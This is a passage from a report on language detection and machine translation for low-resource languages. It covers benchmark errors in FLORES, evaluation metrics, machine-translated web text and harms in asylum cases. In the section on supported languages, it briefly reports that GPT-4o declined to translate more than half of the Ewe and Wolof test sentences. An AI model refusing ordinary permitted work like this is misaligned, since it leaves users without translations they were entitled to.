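GPT-5 almost matched GlotLID on the common languages but was 24 points behind on the African ones. Its false positive rate there was 0.29%, against 0.05% for GlotLID, and the higher rate would put far more wrong pages in a small language's web collection. GlotLID's lead on the 1,351 languages is probably exaggerated, because the test sets include Bible text and GlotLID learned many small languages mainly from the Bible. That part of the test also had only about 11 texts per language.

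GPT-5 scored 9 points higher than GPT-4o on the African languages, and OpenAI has replaced it several times since releasing it in August 2025, so newer models may have closed more of the gap. In the Indian speech test described earlier, though, the more recent Gemini 3.5 Flash still did worse than a dedicated detector on one-second clips. Language models also need far more computing power than GlotLID, so they are poorly suited to sorting a web crawl even where they are accurate.

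### Tweets, stories and mixed sentences

A detector can do badly on a new dataset because it has no labels for some of the languages or because the writing is unfamiliar. Ojo and colleagues ran eight detectors on professional translations, children's stories, tweets and other collections. They scored each detector on all the languages and separately on only those it covered, which makes it possible to tell the two causes apart. The table shows F1 for the two best detectors.

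| | FLORES-200 | SMOL (translations into small languages) | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID, all languages | 93.3 | 64.6 | 71.8 |
| GlotLID, covered languages | 95.7 | 87.1 | 71.8 |
| ConLID, all languages | 94.1 | 61.6 | 59.2 |
| ConLID, covered languages | 95.5 | 86.2 | 60.5 |

On SMOL, most of the drop comes from missing labels, since both detectors cover only 72 of its 111 languages and do much better on those. On tweets, the drop comes from the writing, which is full of slang and abbreviations and sometimes switches language. GlotLID covers all the languages it was scored on there, and none of them is low-resource by the study's grouping. A small language can face both problems at once.

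Sentences that mix two languages are still the hardest for detectors. They almost never named both languages, and named one of the two about half the time, with a strong bias towards English and other dominant languages. People who mix languages in most of their messages will therefore get much worse results than a detector's overall score suggests.

### FLORES-200 and its errors

Most published scores for low-resource translation come from FLORES-200 or its successor, FLORES+. Meta's researchers paid professionals to translate about 3,000 English sentences, taken from Wikimedia's news, travel and children's sites, into 200 languages. Because every language has the same sentences, developers can test any pair directly, such as Hausa to Northern Sotho. The translations were supposed to score at least 90 out of 100 in a quality review before release.

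Native speakers have since found many errors. Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages*, reviewed the dataset's two public parts, one for development and one for final testing. They corrected 63% of the Hausa development sentences but only 7% of the test sentences. For isiZulu they corrected 19% and 22%, and for Northern Sotho and Xitsonga between 6% and 8%. The large gap between the two Hausa parts may mean that different people translated or checked them.

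Some of the errors change the meaning. The Hausa version translated "Planned Parenthood" word for word, so it no longer referred to an organisation. The isiZulu version did the same with Whitehall, the London street. One Northern Sotho sentence implied that a baby born by Caesarean section had also undergone the operation. Many of the wrong word choices in Hausa matched the output of Google Translate, and the reviewers suspected that the translators had used machine translation. If so, a system that makes the same mistakes as Google Translate would score higher for them.

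The reviewers also cite complaints that the texts for several Arabic dialects are nearly identical to Standard Arabic, and that the Cantonese text contains Mandarin in traditional characters. *Towards Afrocentric NLP for African Languages* (2022) reports that a linguist who checked the Yorùbá text found inconsistent spellings and incorrect tone marks.

For *Languages Still Left Behind* (Taguchi, Mai and colleagues, 2025), one native speaker of each of four languages checked the first 50 development sentences. The speakers judged 34 correct in Japanese, 27 in Asante Twi, 12 in South Azerbaijani and only 1 in Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar. In one of the original sentences, police ask protesters to return to the pavement because of the traffic. The Jinghpaw translation told people to move sideways and organise the houses blocking the way.

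FLORES's developers had not published the formula behind their 90% standard, so Taguchi and colleagues devised two of their own. The first gives each sentence 3 points if it is correct, 2 for a minor error, 1 for a major one and none for a critical one, then divides the total by the maximum possible. All four languages scored below 90%, ranging from 40% for Jinghpaw to 76% for Japanese. The second counts errors relative to the number of words, and Asante Twi passed it with 94%. These figures are rough because each language had only one judge and 50 sentences, but the Jinghpaw text would fail under any reasonable formula.

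Some of the English sentences would be hard for any translator. The Jinghpaw speaker had no accepted term for a motor-racing "pit stop", or for "spring", since the region doesn't have four seasons. When the researchers trained a translation system on good, natural Jinghpaw text, it scored poorly on FLORES+ but improved greatly on their own test set. A developer who relied only on FLORES+ could have discarded the better system.

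### BOUQuET's different design

Meta's researchers designed a newer test, *BOUQuET* (Andrews, Artetxe and colleagues, 2025), to avoid several of these problems. Linguists wrote the original sentences in seven languages other than English, including Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish. The sentences form whole paragraphs and cover eight kinds of writing, among them dialogue, social media posts and instructions. Because the linguists wrote the text for the test, no system could have been trained on a copy already online. The sentences avoid specialist terms so that people who are not professional translators can contribute.

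Translators can work from whichever of the main languages they know best. Andrews and colleagues point out that it is much easier to find people who speak Guarani and Spanish than Guarani and English. Alastruey and colleagues report that translation companies that worked only from English charged more and delivered worse translations. By March 2026 the test covered 275 languages, 18 of them through volunteers.

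Whether a new system looks better than an older one can depend on the test. On FLORES+, Meta's OMT-LLaMA scored 50.6 on chrF++ for translation from low-resource languages into English, slightly below the older NLLB-200, which scored 50.9. On BOUQuET, OMT-LLaMA led by 38.7 to 32.1. One likely reason is that Meta built NLLB-200 around the FLORES-200 languages, whereas BOUQuET includes many languages that NLLB-200 does not support.

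BOUQuET also has weaknesses. Meta produced both the test and the models that do best on it. Commercial translators produced the versions in most of the languages, and these could contain the same kinds of errors as FLORES-200 until speakers check them. The text is public, so it may end up in the training data of future systems.

### When the Bible is both textbook and exam

Together, the Bible, FLORES+ and BOUQuET provide tests in 1,714 language varieties. FLORES+ covers 213 of them and BOUQuET 275, so for at least 1,226 the Bible is the only test. Alastruey and colleagues held back the Gospel of John for testing because it differs most from the other Gospels, but about 30% of its verses still closely match the meaning of verses elsewhere in the Bible.

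Meta's researchers also accept that models have probably trained on the entire Bible. Competing systems may have trained on the Gospel of John itself, so Meta's comparisons could understate its own models' lead. The scores probably also overstate how well any of the systems would handle everyday text.

Some language detectors have been tested on the same kind of text they were trained on. GlotLID scored 93.0 on Bible text in 927 languages, but its training text for most of the smaller ones was also mainly the Bible. Franc's best result, 95.9, was on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the text its developer had trained it on. *CommonLID* concludes that nobody can currently measure detection meaningfully for the languages with the least text, because there is no separate text to test on.

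### Do the scores agree with speakers?

Even with a good test set, a developer needs a way to score thousands of translations without paying people to read them all. chrF does this with little computation but can miss a change of meaning. Learned metrics such as COMET and MetricX are neural networks trained on people's ratings of translations, mostly in large languages, to predict the rating a person would give.

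Alastruey and colleagues compared scores from automatic metrics with human ratings for 144 pairs of source and target languages. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the metric puts translations in the same order as the raters and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The table shows the best result for each metric. "Large" languages have at least 50 million parallel sentences, and all others count as "smaller".

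| | Between large languages | Between smaller languages |
|---|---|---|
| chrF++ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| xCOMET | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| MetricX | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| BLASER 3 (Meta's own) | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Learned metrics are clearly better than letter counting for translations between large languages. For translations between smaller languages, xCOMET, a version of COMET, is no better than the letter-counting metric chrF++, and no metric agrees closely with the raters. Agreement was among the lowest for translations from English into Plains Cree and from French into Zarma, a language of Niger, where there were hardly any good translations to rank.

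Learned metrics often miss output in the wrong language, so Meta's researchers multiplied each metric's score by GlotLID's confidence that the output was in the requested language. A score of 0.8 falls to 0.76 if that confidence is 95% and to 0.04 if it is 5%. The correction raised BLASER 3's agreement with human raters from 0.47 to 0.52. It slightly lowered chrF++'s agreement, probably because chrF++ already penalises output in the wrong language by comparing its letters with those of a translation in the right language.

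The correction makes the translation score depend on accurate language detection. Meta also used GlotLID to select the web text for its artificial sentence pairs. If GlotLID often labels text in a large language as its small neighbour, the translation model learns from the mislabelled text and produces the large language when a user asks for the small one. GlotLID labels that output as the small language too, so the score stays high.

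Meta has human ratings for some languages, and they show that the correction helps on average in those languages. Most of the 1,600 languages in the Bible test have no such ratings, so nobody can tell where the detector's errors have distorted the scores. Improving the detector would help, but a developer would still need speakers to confirm that it had improved.

### Metrics for African languages

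Some researchers are collecting the missing ratings. *AfriMTE and AfriCOMET* (2023) gathered ratings for 13 African languages and built a metric on a language model trained specially on African text. The metric's rank correlation with human judgments was 0.44.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SSA-COMET*, went further, with over 63,000 ratings of news translations in 13 language pairs. Two native speakers per pair scored the output of up to six systems from 0 to 100. The researchers then trained a new metric on these ratings and tested it on ten of the pairs:

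| | Average over ten pairs | Portuguese to Emakhuwa |
|---|---|---|
| COMET (2022, general) | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| chrF++ | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| AfriCOMET (later version) | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with five rated examples | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| SSA-COMET | 0.63 | 0.33 |

Ratings in the languages concerned helped the new metric agree with speakers almost twice as well as the general one. But it does worse than the letter-counting metric chrF++ on Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique that was absent from the underlying model's training text. Gemini matched the new metric on average and did better on Emakhuwa, but it costs far more to run. The result for chrF++ is probably too favourable, because while cleaning the data the researchers removed translations that people rated among the best and chrF among the worst, and vice versa.

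Human ratings have limits too. The two raters for Twi largely agreed (0.77), but the two for isiZulu barely agreed (0.11), so the researchers left isiZulu out of the test. Systems translated isiZulu relatively well, and raters may struggle to rank translations that are all fairly good. The ratings also measured only whether a translation kept the meaning, so one that sounded foreign or used the wrong level of politeness could still get full marks.

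### What "supported" tells a user

When a company lists a language as supported, its program will usually return some output for it, but users can't tell from the list how good the output is or whether it is equally good in both directions. Meta's system accepts more than 1,600 languages, but in estimates based on the Gospel of John, only about 440 are "passable" and 130 "good", and only for translation into English. NLLB-200 supports Jinghpaw, but the standard measure of its quality compares the output with reference translations, and a speaker accepted only one in fifty of those.

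General chatbots often have no list of supported languages. Li and colleagues had to drop GPT-4o from their Ewe and Wolof tests because it declined to translate more than half of the sentences. Users can see when a chatbot refuses, but a fluent translation in the wrong dialect gives them no sign that anything is wrong.

Better information would not be very expensive. Li and colleagues paid each rater about $590 for 3,300 ratings and paid $700 for the translation of 1,500 sentences, for a total of less than $1,900 per language pair. At those rates, testing translation from English into all of the nearly 250 languages in Google Translate would cost under half a million dollars in fees. Staff time, higher pay in other countries and the difficulty of finding qualified people for the smallest languages would add to that. A company could then publish speakers' ratings next to each language on its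 list.

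## How one wrong label leads to further errors

Researchers usually test language detection and machine translation separately, but in a product the translation system normally uses the detector's label without checking it. A detection error can therefore affect the translation people read, and sometimes ends up on web pages that later systems are trained on.

### One sentence through the chain

Google Translate misidentified the Louisiana Creole sentence from Dent and colleagues as Bambara, and translated the part meaning "to show why it does not work" as "to show coffee li marsh pa". The table reconstructs the steps that led to this result.

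| Step | What the program had | Built-in assumption | Who could notice an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The letters of one sentence | The sentence is in a language on the list | The writer, on seeing "Bambara" |
| Translation | The sentence and the label | The label is right | Someone who knows Bambara or Louisiana Creole |
| Display | An English output | The output reflects the sentence | An English reader puzzled by "coffee" |
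| Correction | The user's choice from a menu | The right language is on the menu | The writer, who cannot enter the right answer |

The system correctly translated *ègzemp* as "example" and *pou montré* as "to show", probably because both resemble French, which it has learned well. But it translated *sòr*, which means "just" here, as "sure", and *kofè*, which means "why", as "coffee".

An English reader who sees "Coffee" can at least tell that something is wrong. On social networks, software more often mistakes the language for French, and the resulting translation may read more smoothly and be harder to doubt. The writer knows what the post means but may never see the translation, while the people who see it usually can't read the original.

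Google's menu also listed the languages a user had recently chosen. Dent and colleagues saw no sign that this list influenced the detector, so a user's earlier corrections did not seem to improve its next guess.

### How the errors multiply

In an invented example, a detector labels 60% of messages in a language correctly, and half of those are translated adequately. Only 30% of all messages are then translated adequately (0.6 × 0.5). Developers normally specify the source language when they test translation, so they would measure 50%.

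| | Label right | Adequate when label is right | Adequate overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Better detection | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Better translation | 60% | 75% | 45% |
| No label for the language | 0% | 75% | 0% |

The last row resembles Dogri's position in Microsoft Translator, where a better translation model would not help anyone who relies on automatic detection.

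In the table, a wrong label always ruins the translation, which is too pessimistic. A Louisiana Creole message translated by a Haitian Creole model may still be understandable. If 10% of wrongly labelled messages are still understandable after translation, the starting point rises from 30% to 34%.

The two percentages can be multiplied only if the 50% was measured on messages that the detector labelled correctly. If testers instead set the language by hand and found half of all messages adequately translated, the share both labelled correctly and translated adequately could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, depending on how often the two programs fail on the same messages. It would probably be above 30%, since short, mixed-language or unusually spelled messages are hard for both.

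### Three designs for an unlisted language

Suppose a tenant writes to her landlord in a language his translation app has no label for, telling him that the heating has failed. He reads only English, which she can't read.

If the app always answers, even when it doesn't recognise the tenant's language, it picks another language and gives the landlord an English sentence. He may recognise it as nonsense, but if it is fluent, he may reply about something she never mentioned. An app that reuses the detected language will translate his reply into that language too, leaving the tenant with a cold flat and a message she can't read. The error has almost no consequences for the company, since neither person can tell exactly what went wrong and report it.

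If the app declines to translate the message, the landlord sees the original and a note that the language is unknown. He knows he has not understood it, so he can look for a neighbour or an interpreter. This takes time and perhaps money, and he may not bother. A confidence threshold strict enough to reject the tenant's message will also reject some messages in listed languages that the app could have translated.

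If the app asks for the language, someone has to choose it from a menu. The landlord has the message but doesn't know the language. The tenant does, but the menu may be in English, and she may not read well in any language. Showing each language's name in its own script would help some users, and playing a recording of the name would help others. Google's shortlist shows that the menu need not list 7,000 languages each time. But if it lists only supported languages and hers is missing, the tenant has to choose a wrong one or give up.

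An app cannot translate a language for which it has no model. When the reader will act on the translation and cannot check it, the safest choice is therefore to decline and say why. It would also help to include a "my language is not listed" option, with space to type or say the language's name. The landlord would then know which interpreter to look for, and the company could count the people whose languages it does not support.

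A rough translation is easier to justify when readers know some of the language, as many members of Louisiana Creole groups do. An app could label a post as Louisiana Creole, translate it with a Haitian Creole model and tell the reader that it had done so. The app would then recognise the language without fully supporting it, which Dent and colleagues suggest is possible.

### Other tools that depend on the label

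Speech recognisers, spell-checkers and programs that read text aloud also need the right language setting. Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization?* places language detection and speech recognition in a middle stage of digitisation, when they help people transcribe and document a language. Machine translation, spell-checking and synthetic speech come in the final stage.

These tools also help to produce each other's training material. Speech recognition needs text for training, text is much easier to collect with speech recognition, and both tasks need accurate language detection. For large languages this cycle sustains itself. For small ones, Dent and colleagues describe a deadlock in which progress on each tool depends on the others. They believe that radio archives and current broadcasts contain enough speech to make many languages mid-resource, but much of it is unusable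 until someone builds the whole chain of tools. Some governments and security agencies have built such systems but cannot release them.

### When machine translations become training text

The label also determines which web pages become training text for a language. Yiddish, a Germanic language written mainly in Hebrew script, has about a million speakers. In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) examined all 143,708 pages that the detector CLD3 had labelled Yiddish in mC4, one of the datasets that Kreutzer and colleagues had audited.

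| Pages labelled Yiddish | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| From known Yiddish sources | 60,587 | 42.2% |
| Apparently machine-translated | 42,765 | 29.8% |
| Hebrew | 31,485 | 21.9% |
| Other or unclear | 8,871 | 6.2% |

The Hebrew pages are ordinary detection errors, and better software could have avoided most of them. Katz and colleagues found them with a small classifier that counts sequences of two to four letters and chooses only between Hebrew and Yiddish. It agreed with the language marked in the web address on 99.6% of about 50,000 pages. Choosing between two languages is much easier than choosing among all the languages CLD3 can detect.

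Researchers identified machine-translated Yiddish pages from the structure of the websites. A template site offers the same page under dozens of language codes, including "yi" for Yiddish. In samples of 50 sites each, suspected sites averaged 25 language editions, while genuine Yiddish sites averaged fewer than one besides Yiddish. The researchers also read pages from several hundred sites. Most of the suspected ones were spam about gambling, games or pornography, which the mainly Hasidic communities who speak Yiddish today would be very unlikely to publish. The method can wrongly flag a government site that publishes in many languages, and it misses translations on sites with only a few editions.

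About 41% of the pages that are neither Hebrew nor unclear appear to be machine-translated. A better language detector would not remove these machine-translated pages, because they are in a kind of Yiddish.

Many everyday Yiddish words come from Hebrew and Aramaic, but machine-translated Yiddish uses fewer of them. They made up 10.2% of the content words on pages from known sources and only 3.6% on machine-translated pages. When Katz and colleagues had Llama 3.1 translate 5,287 English sentences, these words made up 1.6% of its content words, compared with 6.2% in the human translations. For example, it often replaced the usual Hebrew-derived words for "family" and "face" with Germanic ones.

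The researchers think that machine-translated training text contributed to this. Llama may also have drawn on German because its training data contained so little Yiddish, and the comparison cannot separate the two causes. Further training on 915 million words of Yiddish, mostly from digitised books, raised the share to 4.7%. Scores from the automatic metric COMET hardly reflected the difference in vocabulary, so a developer who relied on them could have missed the problem.

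### How much of the web is machine-translated

The Yiddish evidence covers one language in one dataset, but Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in 90 languages in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*. They started from a public collection of sentence pairs that programs had matched across the web, and joined pairs that shared a sentence. For example, if English "hello" is paired with Spanish "hola" and also with Portuguese "olá", the three form one group. This produced 2.2 billion groups containing 6.4 billion sentences.

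About 57% of the sentences were in groups of three or more languages. Sentences in the ten largest languages belonged to groups of 4.0 languages on average, and sentences in the ten smallest belonged to groups of 8.6. Few publishers would pay people to translate a page into eight languages. Translations in the larger groups were also worse. Pairs from groups of two languages scored 74.5 on an automatic quality estimate, and pairs from groups of eight or more scored 68.3.

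The sentences in large groups were shorter and more predictable. Linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences by subject. They classed 22.5% of the sentences in groups of two as conversation and opinion, compared with 40.1% of those in groups of eight or more. Thompson and colleagues searched the web for a hundred of these and found that most came from low-effort articles, such as advice on being taken more seriously at work or tips for new boat owners. They suspect that publishers write these articles in English and translate them in bulk to earn advertising money. A model that learns a small language from such pages would learn a lot of advice translated from English, along with the translation errors.

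Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation produced a large share of all web text in low-resource languages, but they give no percentage. They could compare the number of translated sentences with the total number of sentences only for the 54 largest of the 90 languages. They scored translation quality only for pairs of English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, so their evidence for smaller languages is the size of the groups of matching sentences. The program that matched the sentences was also more likely to pick up machine translations than human ones, which probably increased the amount of machine translation they found.

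Supporting evidence comes from ParaCrawl, one of the cleaner datasets in the audit by Kreutzer and colleagues. Its developers told Thompson and colleagues that they used simple rules to remove the output of common translation plug-ins, and that this removed most of the sentence pairs they had collected in low-resource languages that popular translation systems support.

The study covers only fairly common languages, using web pages from December 2017 to February 2020. A language that no product can translate into would not have this problem, so Louisiana Creole has probably avoided it. But Google Translate added 110 languages in 2024, so bulk publishers can now produce pages in those too.

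### Wikipedia editions in small languages

Wikipedia supplies much of the training text in small languages. Developers also use it to train detectors, so a detector can learn what a language looks like from a bad article.

*How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, a 2024 audit of data quality across Wikipedia's editions, cites earlier findings that some small editions contain machine-translated text that native speakers cannot understand. Editors of the Egyptian Arabic edition mass-produced articles by template translation. *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (2024) cites experiments in which models trained on bot-generated or template-translated articles did worse than models trained on human-written ones. It also argues that such articles misrepresent Egyptian speakers because they do not reflect the speakers' own views and culture.

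The Greenlandic Wikipedia no longer exists as a separate edition. On 12 September 2025 a member of Wikimedia's Language Committee accepted a proposal to close it, in a comment reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*. About 60,000 people speak Greenlandic, an official language, but only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Experimental Greenlandic translation programs had produced some of the text, and AI tools such as Google Translate had produced more recent additions, which were often nonsense. The only active administrator, who had academic expertise in Greenlandic, had been deleting it.

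The committee member cited the risk of harm to the language, the lack of active users and an apparently negative attitude in Greenland to the project. Any remaining content was to move to the Incubator, the site where new editions start, so that speakers could use it later. Closing the edition stops new nonsense from appearing there but does not remove copies that developers have already downloaded.

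Translation software was only part of the cause, since an edition with a dozen regular editors could have deleted the bad articles. Eurac Research's *Greenland* treats the case as part of a wider marginalisation of the language. Many Greenlanders study in Denmark, where universities use Danish and English, and public authorities often write legal documents in Danish.

By contrast, Nawat, an Indigenous language of El Salvador, had people able to judge its articles before it had its own Wikipedia edition. Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026) describes how a collective of elders, heritage speakers and new learners spent several years running workshops, coining new words and translating the site's menus, a requirement for leaving the Incubator.

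Larger Wikipedia communities also have to deal with bad translations. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* reports that editors investigated an organisation called OKA, which instructed contractors to paste articles into chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The editors could trace the problem to its source because there were enough of them to check the articles and the organisation's public spreadsheet, whereas one person had to do that work for the Greenlandic edition.

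### Can artificial text help?

Developers create artificial text on purpose, as in back-translation, and it often improves a model. They know which sentences a machine produced, so they can adjust how much of it they use. Text from the web doesn't come with that information, so a developer would first have to detect the machine-produced sentences.

Detecting machine translation one sentence at a time is difficult. In *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) asked three language models from 2025 whether sentences came from a human or a machine translator. On Swahili sentences from FLORES+, GPT-5 recognised 75% of the human translations but only 14% of the machine ones. If a developer used it to filter 1,000 such sentences, half of them machine-translated, it would keep 375 human translations and 430 machine ones, raising the machine-translated share from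 50% to 53%. Gemini 2.5 Pro would leave the share at about 51%, and Claude Opus 4 would lower it to 49%. All three did better on a second, more conversational set of Swahili sentences, where Gemini did best and would lower the share to 41%.

Newer models may do better. Yemanberhan and colleagues also trained smaller models to detect machine translation. These were accurate on legal text from translation systems they had seen in training, but they missed much more machine translation when the system or subject was new. Passages of up to 300 tokens (pieces of words) were easier to classify than single sentences. The worst translations were the easiest to detect, so a filter can remove some of the most harmful text. Evidence about a whole website, such as the number of language editions that Katz and colleagues counted, seems more promising than the wording of one sentence.

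Results are much better when the artificial text is labelled from the start. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated 155 million good English web documents into 36 languages and recorded each document's source and translation system. They trained small language models on either this text or web text from HPLT, and tested them in Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish. The models trained on translations reached the HPLT model's final score with about 72% less text. With equal amounts of text, they scored about 15% higher.

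The translated text also came from better sources, since the English documents had passed a strict quality filter. The experiment therefore does not show that translation itself is an advantage. The researchers trained each model only once. Many of the tests also began as English questions, and the researchers found that test items tended to resemble the translated documents more closely than the HPLT ones. In both written standards of Norwegian, models trained on text by native writers did better on idioms and local knowledge.

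Training on both native and translated text, together or in turn, seems to work better than training on translations alone. In *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, Velasco and Roque (2025) trained models on English text translated into Indonesian or Tamil, then on native text. These beat models trained on the same amount of native text alone. The Tamil models also beat one trained on 5 billion tokens of native text, although they had seen at most half as much native text. *TransBERT* (2026) reports an earlier finding that a Basque model trained only on text translated from Spanish was competitive with one trained on native text but did not beat it. Adding the translations to the native text produced a better model.

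None of these languages is among the smallest. Idahl and colleagues' collection has 182 times as much Maltese and 153 times as much Irish as HPLT's latest release, but their main comparison of five languages included neither. One native speaker per language rated sample translations in seven larger languages, including French, Polish and Finnish. Labelling machine translation output in a language like Greenlandic would let developers leave it out of training data, but would not make nonsensical text useful.

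## Consequences in asylum, courts and health care

A bad translation does the most harm when an official or a doctor acts on it and the person concerned cannot check it. Asylum seekers are often in this position. Many have no evidence except their own account, so officials compare what they wrote with what they said in interviews, and may treat any difference as a sign that the story is untrue.

### Errors in asylum statements

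In the best-known case, reported in Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023), an Afghan woman who spoke Pashto told US officials in interviews that she had gone through a particular event alone, but her written statement seemed to mention other people. A court rejected her asylum claim because of the difference. In 2020 Uma Mirkhail, a translator with Respond Crisis Translation, a network of more than 2,500 translators who help migrants, found that an automatic translation tool had changed "I" to "we" in the documents.

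The story relies on Mirkhail's account. Rest of World does not name the tool or the court, or say who used the tool. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, repeats the story without adding evidence. The error is plausible because a sentence with the wrong pronoun is still fluent English and gives a judge no reason to doubt it.

Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond’s language rights interventions* lists this case among those the network's translators later helped to win. Another concerned a Spanish speaker who had survived domestic violence and described abuse by *mi jefe*, which literally means "my boss" but which many people use for "my father". Software translated it literally, and officials at first denied the claim. This account also comes only from the network.

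Carlos, a Brazilian in his forties who had fled gang activity, spent six months in immigration detention in California. Context, a news site run by the Thomson Reuters Foundation, reports that he speaks Portuguese and cannot read. To fill in his asylum form, he spoke into a tablet, and an app translated the recording. The form that went to the court had the wrong names for his city and state, and some sentences were reversed. Samara Zuza, who later worked on his case as a translator, thinks these mistakes led to the rejection of his first attempts to get out of detention. He left in May 2020, after they had started working together.

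Carlos's case went wrong because people relied on an app for a legal document and nobody checked the result. Speech recognition and translation can each introduce errors, and Carlos could not have read the form even in Portuguese. Portuguese is not a low-resource language, so a lack of training text does not explain what happened.

Both articles mention a figure of 40%, but for different things. In Context, the network's founder, Ariel Koren, passes on one translator's estimate that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan asylum cases he had worked on. In Rest of World, Muhammed Yaseen, a member of the network's Afghan team, predicts that at least 40% of asylum decisions would be wrong if officials relied on machines. Neither figure is a measurement, and translators tend to see the cases in which something has already gone wrong.

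Nobody outside the US government knows how often its immigration agencies use machine translation. In 2019 the news organisation ProPublica reported that officials were instructed to use Google Translate to check refugees' social media accounts. Large translation companies that advertise machine translation have contracts with the agencies, but each agency decides whether to use it. The Justice Department and Immigration and Customs Enforcement did not respond to questions from the news outlet Context. Google told Context that it tested each of the 133 languages it then supported against a high standard.

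### Indigenous speakers processed in Spanish

Many speakers of small languages never get to use a translation app because officials assume that they speak Spanish. *Lost in Translation* (Pacheco, 2026) collects examples from earlier research and advocacy reports. In 2005, US border officers interviewed a Guatemalan woman in Spanish, although she mainly spoke Akateco, a Mayan language. They held her for twenty days and sent her home because she had not shown a credible fear of persecution. When she returned in 2015, officials accepted that she was in danger, but her earlier removal permanently barred her from asylum.

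A teenager who spoke only Mam, another Mayan language, signed papers in an Arizona detention centre in 2014 and learned from another detainee that he had agreed to his own deportation. Fidelia, also a Mam speaker, failed her first interview, which was in Spanish, and a judge upheld the result. A legal charity got her a second interview, in Mam, and she passed. Her case is the clearest evidence that the interview language mattered, because she described the same events both times.

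*Deportation by Language* (Becker, 2026) looks for the same pattern in US immigration court data. The table shows the percentage of asylum cases that ended in denial.

| Language in the court record | 2000 to mid-2025 | 2023 only |
|---|---|---|
| Q'eqchi' | 87 | 73 |
| K'anjob'al | 86 | 79 |
| K'iche' | 83 | 75 |
| Spanish | 74 | 59 |
| All asylum seekers | 58 | 48 |

The gap in denial rates between speakers of Mayan languages and Spanish speakers does not prove that language caused the denials, because outcomes also depend heavily on where the court is. Mam speakers lost only 50% of their cases, which Becker attributes to the large Mam community in Oakland, whose cases go to the San Francisco court. That court denied 19% of claims in 2023. Differences in nationality and access to lawyers could also explain part of the gap. However, the court data leave out Indigenous people whom officials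 recorded as Spanish speakers, and they may have fared worst.

These cases involved no software, but the error and its effects resemble those of a detector with a very high prior for Spanish and no label for Mam. When files list Mam speakers as Spanish speakers, the statistics show little demand for Mam, and officials can keep describing it as a rare language that does not justify more interpreters. Estimates of the share of Indigenous-language speakers among recent arrivals at the southern US border range from 10% to 44%, largely because nobody counts them properly.

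Officials also sometimes provide no interpretation at all. *Deaf migrants deported without access to sign language interpreters* (Brisbin, 2026) reports on deaf people who could not understand the official actions that led to their deportation.

### Machine translation as evidence

The strongest evidence about individual errors comes from criminal courts, where judges have compared the original words with the translation. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026), a post on the blog The Professional Interpreter, describes two such cases, both involving Spanish and Google Translate.

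In 2017 a Kansas state trooper used Google Translate to ask Omar Cruz-Zamora for permission to search his car. It produced *¿Puedo buscar el auto?*, which is closer to "Can I look for the car?" Cruz-Zamora agreed, and the trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. A federal court ruled in 2018 that Cruz-Zamora had not clearly consented to a search, so prosecutors could not use the drugs as evidence.

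In Pennsylvania in 2018, a state trooper and Vismani Canales Carmenates passed a phone back and forth to translate their conversation. One reply was translated as "you already see the see a bear for the girl". The trooper carried on, although he had professionally translated consent forms in his vehicle. The trial court excluded the evidence he found, and an appeal court upheld that decision in 2021.

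These failures involved widely spoken languages and Google's older system, which the company has since begun to replace with Gemini for some languages. The defendants also had lawyers with a strong reason to examine the translation. An asylum seeker may have no lawyer and has to prove their claim.

More recent cases involve chatbots. On 5 October 2026 a British immigration tribunal ruled in the appeal of a man who said that he belonged to the Muslim Brotherhood. In *AA v SOSHD*, Lee (2026) describes a witness letter that ended with an offer, evidently added by a chatbot, to adapt the text to "a formal affidavit format". When the judge asked about it, the witness explained that he had written the letter in Arabic, used ChatGPT to translate it and asked his daughter to compare the two versions.

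The judge criticised the solicitors for filing the letter without noticing the stray sentence. The other side did not argue that the translation made the letter less reliable. Unlike Carlos's form, the translation had been checked by someone who knew both languages. The ruling is good evidence of how people now use chatbots in asylum cases, but the translation does not seem to have contained an important error.

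Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that the Home Office uses generative AI in every asylum decision, including a tool that summarises the case. Specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. The tool does not translate, but any mistranslation already in the file could pass into the summary.

### Germany's dialect software

Since 2017, Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) has used a program called DIAS (Dialect Identification Assistance System) to estimate from asylum seekers' voices which dialect they speak, as a clue to where they come from. The agency uses it when applicants have no identity documents or when it suspects that their documents are false.

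Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026) describes how it works:

1. An official dials an internal number, and the applicant describes a picture over the phone for two or three minutes in their mother tongue.
2. The software analyses the recording in several ways. It condenses the sound of the speech into a list of numbers, counts how often each speech sound occurs and examines the sentence structure.
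3. It compares the results with a statistical model of each dialect and reports percentages, such as 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi.
4. Officials compare the most likely dialect with the region where people speak it and with the applicant's stated origin.

The software has models for five groups of Arabic dialects (Maghrebi, Egyptian, Levantine, Iraqi and Gulf) and for Dari and Farsi, the Persian of Afghanistan and Iran. For anything else, it can report "other language" or "other dialect". BAMF added Pashto in July 2022 and dropped it in April 2023. It was planning a Kurdish model in 2022, but DIAS did not cover Kurdish in 2026.

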